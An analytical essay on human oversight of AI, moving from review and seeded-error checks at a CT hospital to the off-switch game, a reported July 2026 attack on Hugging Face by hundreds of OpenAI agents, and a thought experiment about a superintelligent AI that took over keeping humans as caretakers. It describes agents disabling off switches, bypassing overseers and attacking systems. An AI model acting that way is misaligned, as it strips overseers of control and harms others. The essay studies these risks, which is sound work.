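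Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, explain why a deferral system may not correct itself. In their model, the system learns how reliable a language model is only from the cases that experts review. If the language model does well by chance early on at some confidence level, the system may overestimate its accuracy, stop sending such answers to experts and never correct the estimate. Their algorithm reduces this risk by treating the model as less reliable until experts have checked enough of its answers. But they assume that the model's accuracy at each confidence level never changes, so the method isn't designed for an AI that becomes less accurate after a long period of good performance.

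The hospital therefore also needs someone to check a random sample of the unflagged reports. If the radiologist catches half the errors she sees, she needs the following number of checks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| Unflagged reports that are wrong | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 149 |
| 1% | 598 |
| 0.5% | 1,197 |

At six head scans an hour, the hospital produces about 1,000 reports a week. If she checks 50 unflagged reports a week, she will probably catch the 4% failure within three weeks, but a 0.5% failure could last almost six months. These checks cost about $1,900 per 10,000 reports, partly because she will override one correct report. This reduces the net benefit of her reviews in ordinary times from about $6,000 to $4,100.

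The hospital can find some failures sooner by checking more scans when those failures are likely, such as after a software update. It produces 144 head scans a day, so reading all of them for one day after every update would provide almost all of the 149 checks needed to catch the 4% failure.

### What the reviewer sees and approves

To limit automation bias, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's answer. This record also provides evidence for a later audit. If this practice raised the share of errors the radiologist catches from 50% to 90%, she would need 82 checks instead of 149 to find the failure that occurs in 4% of cases.

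The German screening software used a version of this method, giving its warnings after the radiologist had read the scan. Radiologists rejected just over half of the 2,233 warnings they saw, so they weren't accepting them automatically. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected warnings were right.

However, recording a judgement first may lower average accuracy. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. Those who consulted an AI from the start scored 85% on written cases, while those who answered first and then consulted it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the clinicians who consulted the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9 percentage points. This is unsurprising, because the AI alone scored about as well as either group. The AI's answers contained no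 planted mistakes, so the trial can't show which order is better when the AI fails.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, seemed to be biased towards the answer clinicians had pasted in with the case. A hospital can prevent this by having the AI finish its report before it receives the radiologist's.

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that make people think before accepting a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment that tested three of them with 199 people, who had to change a meal to reduce its carbohydrates. One made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another showed it only on request, and the third made people wait for it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with designs that showed the suggestion and an explanation.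 But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others.

Hospital staff may therefore complain most about the interface that protects patients best. Someone who must answer a question before every approval will probably also learn to answer without thinking, so it makes sense to save such questions for decisions that could do serious harm. Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking, for example, what assumption an approval rests on, though they haven't tested whether this works.

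They also recommend batch review, in which an AI agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents all the changes together. The reviewer is interrupted less often and can see how the changes fit together. Claude Code's users rejected whole plans far more often than single steps, which is some evidence that reviewers think more about larger units. But batch review suits only work that people can undo. An agent tidying a database can show its changes before saving them, whereas a radiologist who reviews a day's reports in the evening would catch a bleed too late to help the patient.

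Some actions can't wait to be reviewed in a batch. For these, designers can limit what the system may do without approval. The hospital might let its AI move a scan up the queue but never let it move down a scan that the emergency team has marked urgent, so the radiologist wouldn't have to watch for that mistake. Software can also check things that require no judgement, such as whether the name on the report matches the name on the scan.

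### Planting errors

A reviewer who finds nothing wrong for a month may be careless, or there may have been nothing to find. An organisation can tell the difference with seeded errors, which are known faults placed in the material they review to measure whether they catch them. Airports have done this for years with a method called threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. The screener then learns whether they caught the fake threat.

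Studies of this method have produced findings that matter for a hospital. In *When and Why Threats Go Undetected*, Meuter and Lacherez (2016) analysed four months of results from working screeners. Screeners missed more threats during longer shifts with many bags to check, and their performance declined within the first ten minutes. Tests in a quiet classroom alone would not have shown this.

Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, warn against judging a screener on a few images. They recommend combining results over time and using a large, representative collection of threats. Suppose a hospital wants its radiologists to catch 80% of seeded errors and fails anyone who catches fewer than eight out of ten. A radiologist who catches 80% in the long run would fail about a third of the time, and one who catches only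 60% would pass about a sixth of the time. With 50 seeded errors and a pass mark of 35, the first would fail only 3% of the time and the second would pass about 10% of the time.

Seeded errors may also improve performance. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in simulated baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep finding targets when they became rare again. A radiologist might start her shift with ten minutes of archived scans, including several with bleeds that the AI missed.

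But the hospital can plant only errors that somebody has thought of, and the first premise concerns failures that nobody foresaw. A radiologist could catch every planted small bleed and still miss an unfamiliar kind of mistake. Basing the planted errors on other hospitals' incidents and changing them often would help. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted errors, perhaps because the same patient's scan keeps coming back. Planted errors must never affect treatment, so the software has to withdraw each false report before anyone outside the department can see it.

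Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a signal that the reviewer may need a break, a change of task or retraining. This doesn't rely on reviewers noticing their own tiredness. Punishment would be a poor response to a single miss, because even good reviewers sometimes miss errors.

### Staffing for the bad night

Deferral rules should account for how busy reviewers are. Saketos and colleagues show that the best rule compares the expected harm from an AI error with the full burden of a review, including the delay to later cases. When the queue is full, the system can't refer any more cases to reviewers, however doubtful those cases are.

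That works when the queue is long because the evening is busy. If the queue is long because the AI is malfunctioning and flagging far more cases than usual, the same rule releases more of its answers unchecked when they are least reliable. A sudden rise in flagged cases should therefore bring in more people. Extra people might also have shortened Waymo's backlog in San Francisco.

The hospital can calculate how many people it needs. At its busiest, it might produce 15 head scans an hour, while one radiologist can read ten. If the AI's server crashes, she finds out after five minutes, calls a colleague and starts reading ten minutes later. The colleague arrives half an hour after the call. About five scans are then waiting, and the two of them clear the queue in just over an hour. Without him, the queue would grow by five scans every hour. He can't also be on call for another hospital that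 uses the same AI, for the same reason that ten hospitals couldn't safely share one radiologist.

Reviewers also need relief when they get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms at workshops wrongly marked about 17% of healthy scans as suspicious in the early morning and 28% in the late morning. The paper's system tracks whether a reviewer's recent answers were right and passes her fewer cases as she gets worse. It outperformed ordinary deferral in tests with simulated reviewers, but its drawback as a backstop is that the AI decides more cases alone when she is tired. A hospital could instead call in a colleague when her accuracy drops.

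*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) sets an upper and a lower limit on the person's workload. The upper limit protects her from overload. The lower limit stops the AI from taking nearly all the work, which may help her stay in practice.

### Who checks the reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody who benefits from approving an output should oversee it. In the hospital, the manager whose bonus depends on the AI's savings shouldn't decide how many reports it flags or whether to switch it off. The radiologists who review reports shouldn't choose the seeded errors either, since they would know what to look for.

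Dividing oversight between people can leave gaps. Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for planning oversight on four cases, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. In a hiring case, writing down each person's duties showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants asked for a clear understanding of their role and for contact with other reviewers.

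An organisation can also monitor how people review. Mitchell and colleagues propose looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers who disagree with the AI less as a session goes on, and reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. These signs are easy to measure but hard to interpret. For example, German radiologists spent about half as long on scans labelled normal as on unlabelled ones, which could mean they were using their time well or trusting the label too much. The hospital could tell which only if it knew what they missed.

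Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could reuse the data to judge employees. They also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. A radiologist whose hospital rewards long reviews can leave a scan open without reading it, and one whose hospital rewards disagreement can reword harmless sentences in the AI's reports. They leave open how best to handle these problems.

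One reasonable compromise is to show managers only the department's results, and to show each radiologist's results only to her and a training lead. The hospital would still need a rule for radiologists who repeatedly fail, because patients have a claim to a competent reviewer. It should agree the rule with staff before collecting any data. Seeded errors are somewhat harder to game than review times, because catching them is close to what the hospital wants radiologists to do.

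### A specification for the CT hospital

The following specification combines the measures above. It roughly follows Gaube and colleagues' template, in which an organisation writes down what its overseers watch for, who they are, and when they may intervene. All the numbers are illustrative. A "blind" reading is one the radiologist records before seeing the AI's report.

| Part | Rule | The hospital fails if |
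|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | A radiologist reviews the 5% of reports that the AI flags and reads 50 others a week blind, chosen at random. | She completes fewer than 45 blind readings in any week. |
| Updates | For 24 hours after any change to the scanner or the AI, radiologists read every scan blind before its report goes out. | Anyone makes a change without this check. |
| First trigger | If a second radiologist confirms a miss in the random sample, or the AI reports fewer than 70 bleeds in a week, the department reads the next 100 unflagged scans blind. | These readings start more than an hour after the trigger. |
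| Second trigger | If those readings reveal a confirmed miss, the radiologist on duty suspends the AI. | The AI is still running 15 minutes later. |
| Staffing | One radiologist is on site and a second can arrive within 30 minutes. Neither covers another hospital with the same AI. | Any shift lacks either of them. |
| Authority | The radiologist on duty can suspend the AI alone. Restarting it takes the head of department and the safety officer together. | A manager overrules or penalises a suspension made in good faith. |
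| Seeded errors | The safety officer plants 50 every three months across the department. | Radiologists catch fewer than 35. |
| Unaided skill | Each year, every radiologist on the rota reads 50 archived scans with bleeds and 50 without, mixed together. | She finds fewer than 45 of the bleeds or raises more than five false alarms. |
| Outages | The hospital holds two unannounced drills a year, one of them at night. | Any urgent scan waits more than 30 minutes for a report. |

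The two triggers are meant to catch a real failure without shutting down a working AI too often. If a radiologist finds 90% of the AI's misses when she reads blind, the random sample will contain a confirmed miss about once a year when the AI is working normally. The next 100 readings have a 4% chance of revealing another miss, so a false shutdown would happen in this way less than once in 25 years. After the faulty update, those 100 readings would have a 97% chance of revealing another miss.

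Counting the bleeds the AI reports each week takes almost no effort. The AI normally reports about 99 a week. After the faulty update that would fall to about 60, and a count below 70 would hardly ever happen by chance. The count wouldn't catch a fault that caused as many false alarms as misses.

If the fault begins with a known update, the radiologist would on average find the first miss within about five hours and correct it before the report went out. Otherwise, finding a miss through the random sample would take about four days on average, and by then about 20 patients with a bleed would have received a wrong report. The hospital could shorten this delay by reading more scans blind.

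For the outage drill, the safety officer hides the AI's reports without warning. The AI keeps running, and a radiologist who isn't part of the drill watches its results and steps in if the others miss something serious. The safety officer records when the staff notice, when they start reading and when each urgent report is ready. The limit is 30 minutes because the earlier patient needed surgery to begin within an hour, and phoning the surgeon and preparing the operation took half of that time. Some drills should also block access to the patient records or have the second radiologist ignore the phone, so that staff don't practise for only one kind of failure. If the hospital fails a drill, it keeps a second radiologist on site at night until it passes a new one.

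These measures would cost about $326,000 a year, or $6 per scan, excluding the drills and the cost of keeping one radiologist on site. A full blind reading takes longer than the $2 check in the earlier calculation. A radiologist who is paid $200 an hour and reads ten scans an hour costs $20 per scan. At that rate, the random sample would cost about $52,000 a year, the extra readings after monthly updates $35,000, and the yearly tests $20,000 for a department of ten. Paying the second radiologist $25 an hour to stay within reach would add $219,000.

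The earlier figures for severe errors put the average cost of a miss at about $11,000, so one week of the faulty update would cost about $420,000. The whole arrangement pays for itself if it prevents one such week a year. If such a week happens only once in five years, the second radiologist would be justified only if outages were frequent or dangerous. The random sample is easier to justify, because it would pay for itself if it shortened such a failure by one week every eight years.

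## Whether people remain a useful reserve once AI outperforms them

The CT hospital's safeguards assume that a radiologist who reads a scan blind will catch most of the AI's mistakes. If the AI keeps improving, nearly every disagreement between them may one day be the radiologist's mistake. Chess players faced this problem long before radiologists. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* points out that the promise of a human in the loop assumes people decide better than AI, and suggests that the promise may be a placeholder.

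### What happened to human–computer chess teams

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov helped start a form of chess in which each player consults a computer. From 2005, online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any mix of people and programs. Players called a human–computer team a centaur.

Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won the 2005 Freestyle Chess Tournament (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). In the final they beat a grandmaster who had a strong colleague and computers of his own. Some grandmasters in the tournament had ratings about 1,000 points above theirs. *Modeling the Centaur* reports that human–machine teams outperformed the best people and the best machines between 2005 and 2008. The players said they had worked out what they did better than their program, even though the program was superhuman.

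*Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* reports less clear results. It used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by teams and 849 by computers from the same years. Teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but they took slightly less than half of the top places in a ranking by average size of mistake.

By 2014 the teams' lead was small. Nickel (2014), in *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, gave interim results from a tournament he was directing, in which teams led programs playing alone by 53.5 points to 42.5. Twenty of the teams' 24 wins came with white, which moves first and can make more use of a prepared opening. With black they won four and lost nine. People helped by comparing programs that disagreed and by steering the game towards an opposing program's weaknesses, but they also lost time and made mistakes. One player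 missed a win because he trusted programs that rated the position as a draw, while his opponent was watching another program analyse the winning move.

In 2017 a program playing alone won a freestyle chess tournament, and the best team came third. Correspondence chess, in which players may use programs and think for days about a move, now almost always ends in a draw. *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), in The Spectator, reports one win in 120 games of the 2020–22 world championship, excluding two odd wins by the champion, Jon Edwards. In those two games, one opponent had apparently entered the wrong move, and the other seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Edwards recalls that as late as 2017 he could still win with ideas that programs had missed. He thinks programs based on neural networks have since removed most of that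 advantage.

The draws leave little room for a human contribution, though they don't prove that people add nothing, because all the players had strong programs and even perfect play may not win a game of chess. Programs are also taking over the choice between programs, which used to be a large part of the human's job. Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) describes a program that combines up to ten chess systems and plays better than AlphaZero, one of the strongest systems, does alone. A hospital that uses two programs to read scans might likewise find that a third is better than a radiologist at deciding which of them to believe.

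So people can improve on a superhuman machine for a while, but the advantage then disappears. The chess record covers only ordinary play, though, and people could still beat the Go program KataGo once they knew its weakness. Chess also doesn't show how useful people are when a computer is down and they have to keep others alive without it.

### Jobs that don't require better judgement

Judging an AI's output is only one of the things a backstop may have to do.

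| Job | What the person needs | Once the AI judges better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge an output | To be right when the AI is wrong | Rarely helps, and may do net harm |
| Stop the system | Evidence of a fault, and a switch that works | Still possible if the harm is visible |
| Restore the system | A version or state known to be safe, and a way back to it | Still possible with practice |
| Replace the system | Enough skill for the urgent part of the task | Still useful if the alternative is nothing |

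If the hospital's AI now misses one bleed in 1,000 and the radiologist misses 50, she shouldn't overrule it on a single scan without an unusually good reason. But she can still suspend it if the number of bleeds it reports each week drops sharply, and read urgent scans when the server is down. An engineer who can't read scans can still reinstall last month's version.

These jobs also get harder as AI improves. A better AI makes a mistaken shutdown more harmful, because the hospital has to rely on a worse reader during the shutdown. Some tasks may also become too complex for people to do by hand, such as balancing a power grid with millions of batteries second by second. People could take over from the AI only if engineers had kept a simpler way to run the grid, perhaps one that supplies only hospitals and water pumps.

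### The off-switch game

Stopping a system also requires that it leave its off switch alone. An AI agent with a fixed goal has a reason to disable the switch, even if nobody programmed it to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed mathematically how uncertainty could remove that reason. In the game, a machine's goal is to do whatever is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is.

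The machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the machine off.

In a simple case, the machine estimates a 70% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it does 10 worth of harm. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine waits and the person always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it is good, which is worth 7 on average. Letting the person decide is therefore worth 3 more than acting at once. This advantage shrinks if the person sometimes blocks a good action or allows a harmful one.

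| How often the person errs | Value of waiting | Gain over acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 7 | +3 |
| 10% | 6 | +2 |
| 20% | 5 | +1 |
| 30% | 4 | 0 |
| 40% | 3 | −1 |

The gain from waiting in this example is 10 × (p − e), where p is the machine's estimate of the chance that the action is harmful and e is how often the person errs. This formula holds when p is below a half. So waiting helps only if the person's error rate is below the machine's estimate of its own. If that estimate is accurate and gives the machine's choice a 99% chance of being right, the person has to be right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, where it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

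The person can be less accurate if the possible harm is much larger than the usual benefit. Suppose the action is worth 10 in 99% of cases but does 500 worth of harm in the other 1%. Waiting for the person's decision is then better than acting without it, as long as the person errs less than about 34% of the time. This favours keeping people able to stop rare disasters, even if they are worse than the machine at ordinary decisions.

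Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a machine whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve:

incentive to wait = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the average of the estimate and σ² is its variance, which measures the machine's uncertainty. The term s measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises, and c is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. If the person pressed the switch at random, s would be zero and the machine would gain nothing by waiting. Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants, because it would then make worse choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

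### When the reason to defer disappears

The off-switch game offers limited reassurance about an AI that outperforms people, because the AI's reason to wait for their decision depends on how well they judge. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, assume a fallible person and conclude that a machine will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the result weakens if the person is irrational or the machine is overconfident. Overconfidence is the greater worry, because an overconfident machine has the least reason to wait when it most needs correcting.

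*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the bell curve and the original model of human mistakes as unrealistic. It works out what the machine would do for any belief and any pattern of human mistakes, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics, though someone would still have to estimate them for real people.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that even a perfectly rational person can give a machine a reason to disable its off switch when each side sees only part of the situation. For example, an AI that orders a hospital's medicines might learn that a supplier is about to close and place an enormous order. The manager sees only the order and sensibly cancels it. If the AI can't explain in time, bypassing her would serve her own interests. An AI that outperforms people will often know things they don't, but the manager can't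 distinguish an AI that bypasses her for a good reason from one that has gone wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their game is also limited because the machine can learn what the person wants only from whether she presses the switch. A machine with other sources of this information might disable the switch, consult those sources and decide for itself. The game also assumes that the machine's goal is the person's good, which leaves open how to train such a machine.

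Several proposals try to protect the switch without relying on the person's accuracy. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of safety values that take priority over its task, and proves that they work in a version of the game. *The Veto Variable* describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for an agent that has no preference between running for a shorter time and running for a longer one. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask.

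These designs suit a human reserve better because the person keeps the power to stop the machine even after it becomes the better judge. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the surgeon's judgement, because the body is the patient's. But the proposals are theoretical, and a proof about a simplified game can't establish that a trained system will behave as designed.

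### Stopping hundreds of agents

The off-switch game has one machine, which announces its plan before it acts. During a test in July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, and then moved to contain them. The attack had been over for a week by then, so even a perfectly reliable off switch would have helped Hugging Face only if someone had known to use it in time.

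After the attack, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. The company could still halt its systems, but it was far too slow to stop the attack. One person checking the 700 agents one at a time, at a minute each, would have needed almost 12 hours.

### People as a reserve for digital intelligence

At the Milken conference, Elon Musk described a much larger reserve. Nordot, a news service, quotes him as saying, "Biological intelligence can serve as a backstop, as a buffer of intelligence." He expects only a tiny share of intelligence to be biological. That alone doesn't rule it out as a useful backstop, since a hospital's emergency generator also supplies a tiny share of its electricity. But in the quoted remark, he didn't explain what people would protect digital intelligence against, or who would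 decide to keep them.

A. Nobody, a pseudonymous writer, gives a fuller argument in a 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essay imagines that a superintelligent AI has taken over and considers why it might let some people live. They could be caretakers who repair its systems after a disaster. The argument needs roughly these premises:

1. A severe solar storm, an electromagnetic pulse or a worldwide malfunction could disable digital systems and their backups together.
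2. People would survive it with their minds intact.
3. They could improvise well enough to get the AI running again.
4. They would want to, because they would depend on it for comfort and safety.
5. For the AI, the benefit of keeping them would outweigh the cost and the risk of rebellion.

An argument that convinces the hospital to keep a radiologist might not convince this AI to keep people, because the hospital is protecting its patients and the AI would be protecting itself.

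The first two premises are partly true. A solar storm can drive damaging currents through long power lines, and one in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, but solar storms do nothing comparable to brains. However, people need water, food and medicine, which are supplied through systems that depend on the same power lines and networks. In a long blackout, a city's repair workers would soon have to look for drinking water. A useful reserve would need its own supplies, tools and printed instructions.

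An AI could also build better backups. It might keep copies of itself and some repair robots switched off in shielded stores, with several different kinds of hardware. Suppose it has three backups, and each has a 90% chance of working after the storm. If their failures are unrelated, all three would fail in one storm out of 1,000. Adding people who would succeed half the time reduces the chance of total failure to one in 2,000. People would help much more if all three backups shared a flaw the AI had overlooked, just as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs shared flaws. So the case for human caretakers depends mainly on failures that even a superintelligent AI can't foresee, and nobody knows how many of those there would be.

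The reserve could also be very small. If the AI needed 10,000 caretakers, that would be about one in 800,000 of the people alive today. A. Nobody expects the AI to keep numbers to a minimum, restrict who may have children and condition people from birth to be content. They would be comfortable but have no say in how they lived.

That treatment could defeat its purpose. One commenter on the essay doubts that people whom the AI has made obedient and content would retain the flexibility that made them worth keeping. The essay concedes that too much control could make the caretakers useless. They would also need regular practice at repairs, because people quickly lose mental skills they don't use.

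A. Nobody also concedes that the AI wouldn't truly need people, calls the premise shaky and presents the scenario as a thought experiment. The essay is therefore poor evidence that people would survive as a reserve. It is more useful as a warning that being needed in an emergency doesn't guarantee that people would be numerous, free or well treated.

### Restoring power by hand and navigating by the stars

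On a smaller scale, people have already served as a reserve for digital systems. On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three electricity companies in western Ukraine and switched off 30 substations. About 230,000 people lost power. Workers drove to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, restoring power within one to six hours. Staff ran parts of the network manually for months while some control systems were still down.

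The workers needed to know which breakers to close, and the breakers had to have manual controls. They didn't have to be better than the computers at running a grid. A company that replaced its equipment with switches that only a computer can operate would lose this reserve, however skilled its staff. The workers also had vans, fuel and working roads because the blackout was regional. Recovering from a blackout that covered a continent for several weeks would have been much harder.

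Attackers can also plan for the human response. A second attack, in December 2016, cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's power for just over an hour. The security company Dragos later concluded that the hackers had meant to do much longer-lasting damage by wrecking equipment when operators restored power. Anyone planning a human reserve against attack should therefore teach people to check that restarting is safe, even if this slows them down.

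The US Naval Academy dropped its course in celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem obsolete. The academy brought the subject back in 2015 because an enemy could jam satellite signals or attack the systems behind them. A navigator with a sextant may be a mile or more out, while a satellite receiver is accurate to within metres. The Navy still wanted people who could use the less accurate method as a reserve, because it fails for different reasons, such as cloud cover, and still works when satellite signals are jammed.

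Both cases show that a much less capable reserve can be worth keeping. But neither involved machines with better general judgement than people, so they can't show that people could understand and repair the systems of a superintelligent AI.

### Who would keep the reserve going

The Navy could change its mind because people were still in charge of it. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose this kind of control even without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions lose a reason to respond to what people want. Each replacement may make sense on its own, but the loss of influence could eventually become an existential catastrophe.

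Being a reserve would do little to prevent this. Striking nurses have influence because a hospital needs them now, whereas a repair crew that a city needs once in thirty years can put little pressure on anyone in the meantime. People might keep the formal right to switch off an AI system long after the economy depended on it so heavily that no government would dare to switch it off.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. If progress is interrupted, institutions might find that they need people again, as the Navy did. The outages of 3 September 2026 may have persuaded some firms to keep staff who can work without AI. But these reversals require a failure bad enough to get attention and mild enough to recover from.

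Even firms that see the danger will tend to pay too little for a reserve that protects everyone. Suppose 100 firms in a region rely on AI for power, payments and deliveries. A team that could restart essential services by hand would cost $5 million a year and save each firm an average of $200,000 a year in losses from outages. Together the firms would save $20 million, but none would pay $5 million alone. If they split the bill, each would pay $50,000 and gain $150,000 overall. But a firm that refused to pay would still get its power back with everyone else, so each has a reason to leave the bill to the others.

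The firms would also underestimate what the team is worth, because their accounts don't include harm to other people, such as a family that spends a week without heating. And a firm worth $50 million can't lose more than that in a disaster, so it has little financial reason to prevent the part of a $500 million loss that would fall on others.

Cities solved a similar problem by paying for fire brigades out of taxes, and a government could fund a human reserve the same way. But fires are common enough that voters remember why they pay for the brigades, while a reserve against the failure of advanced AI might go unused for decades. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the public would also be losing its power to insist on a reserve over that time.
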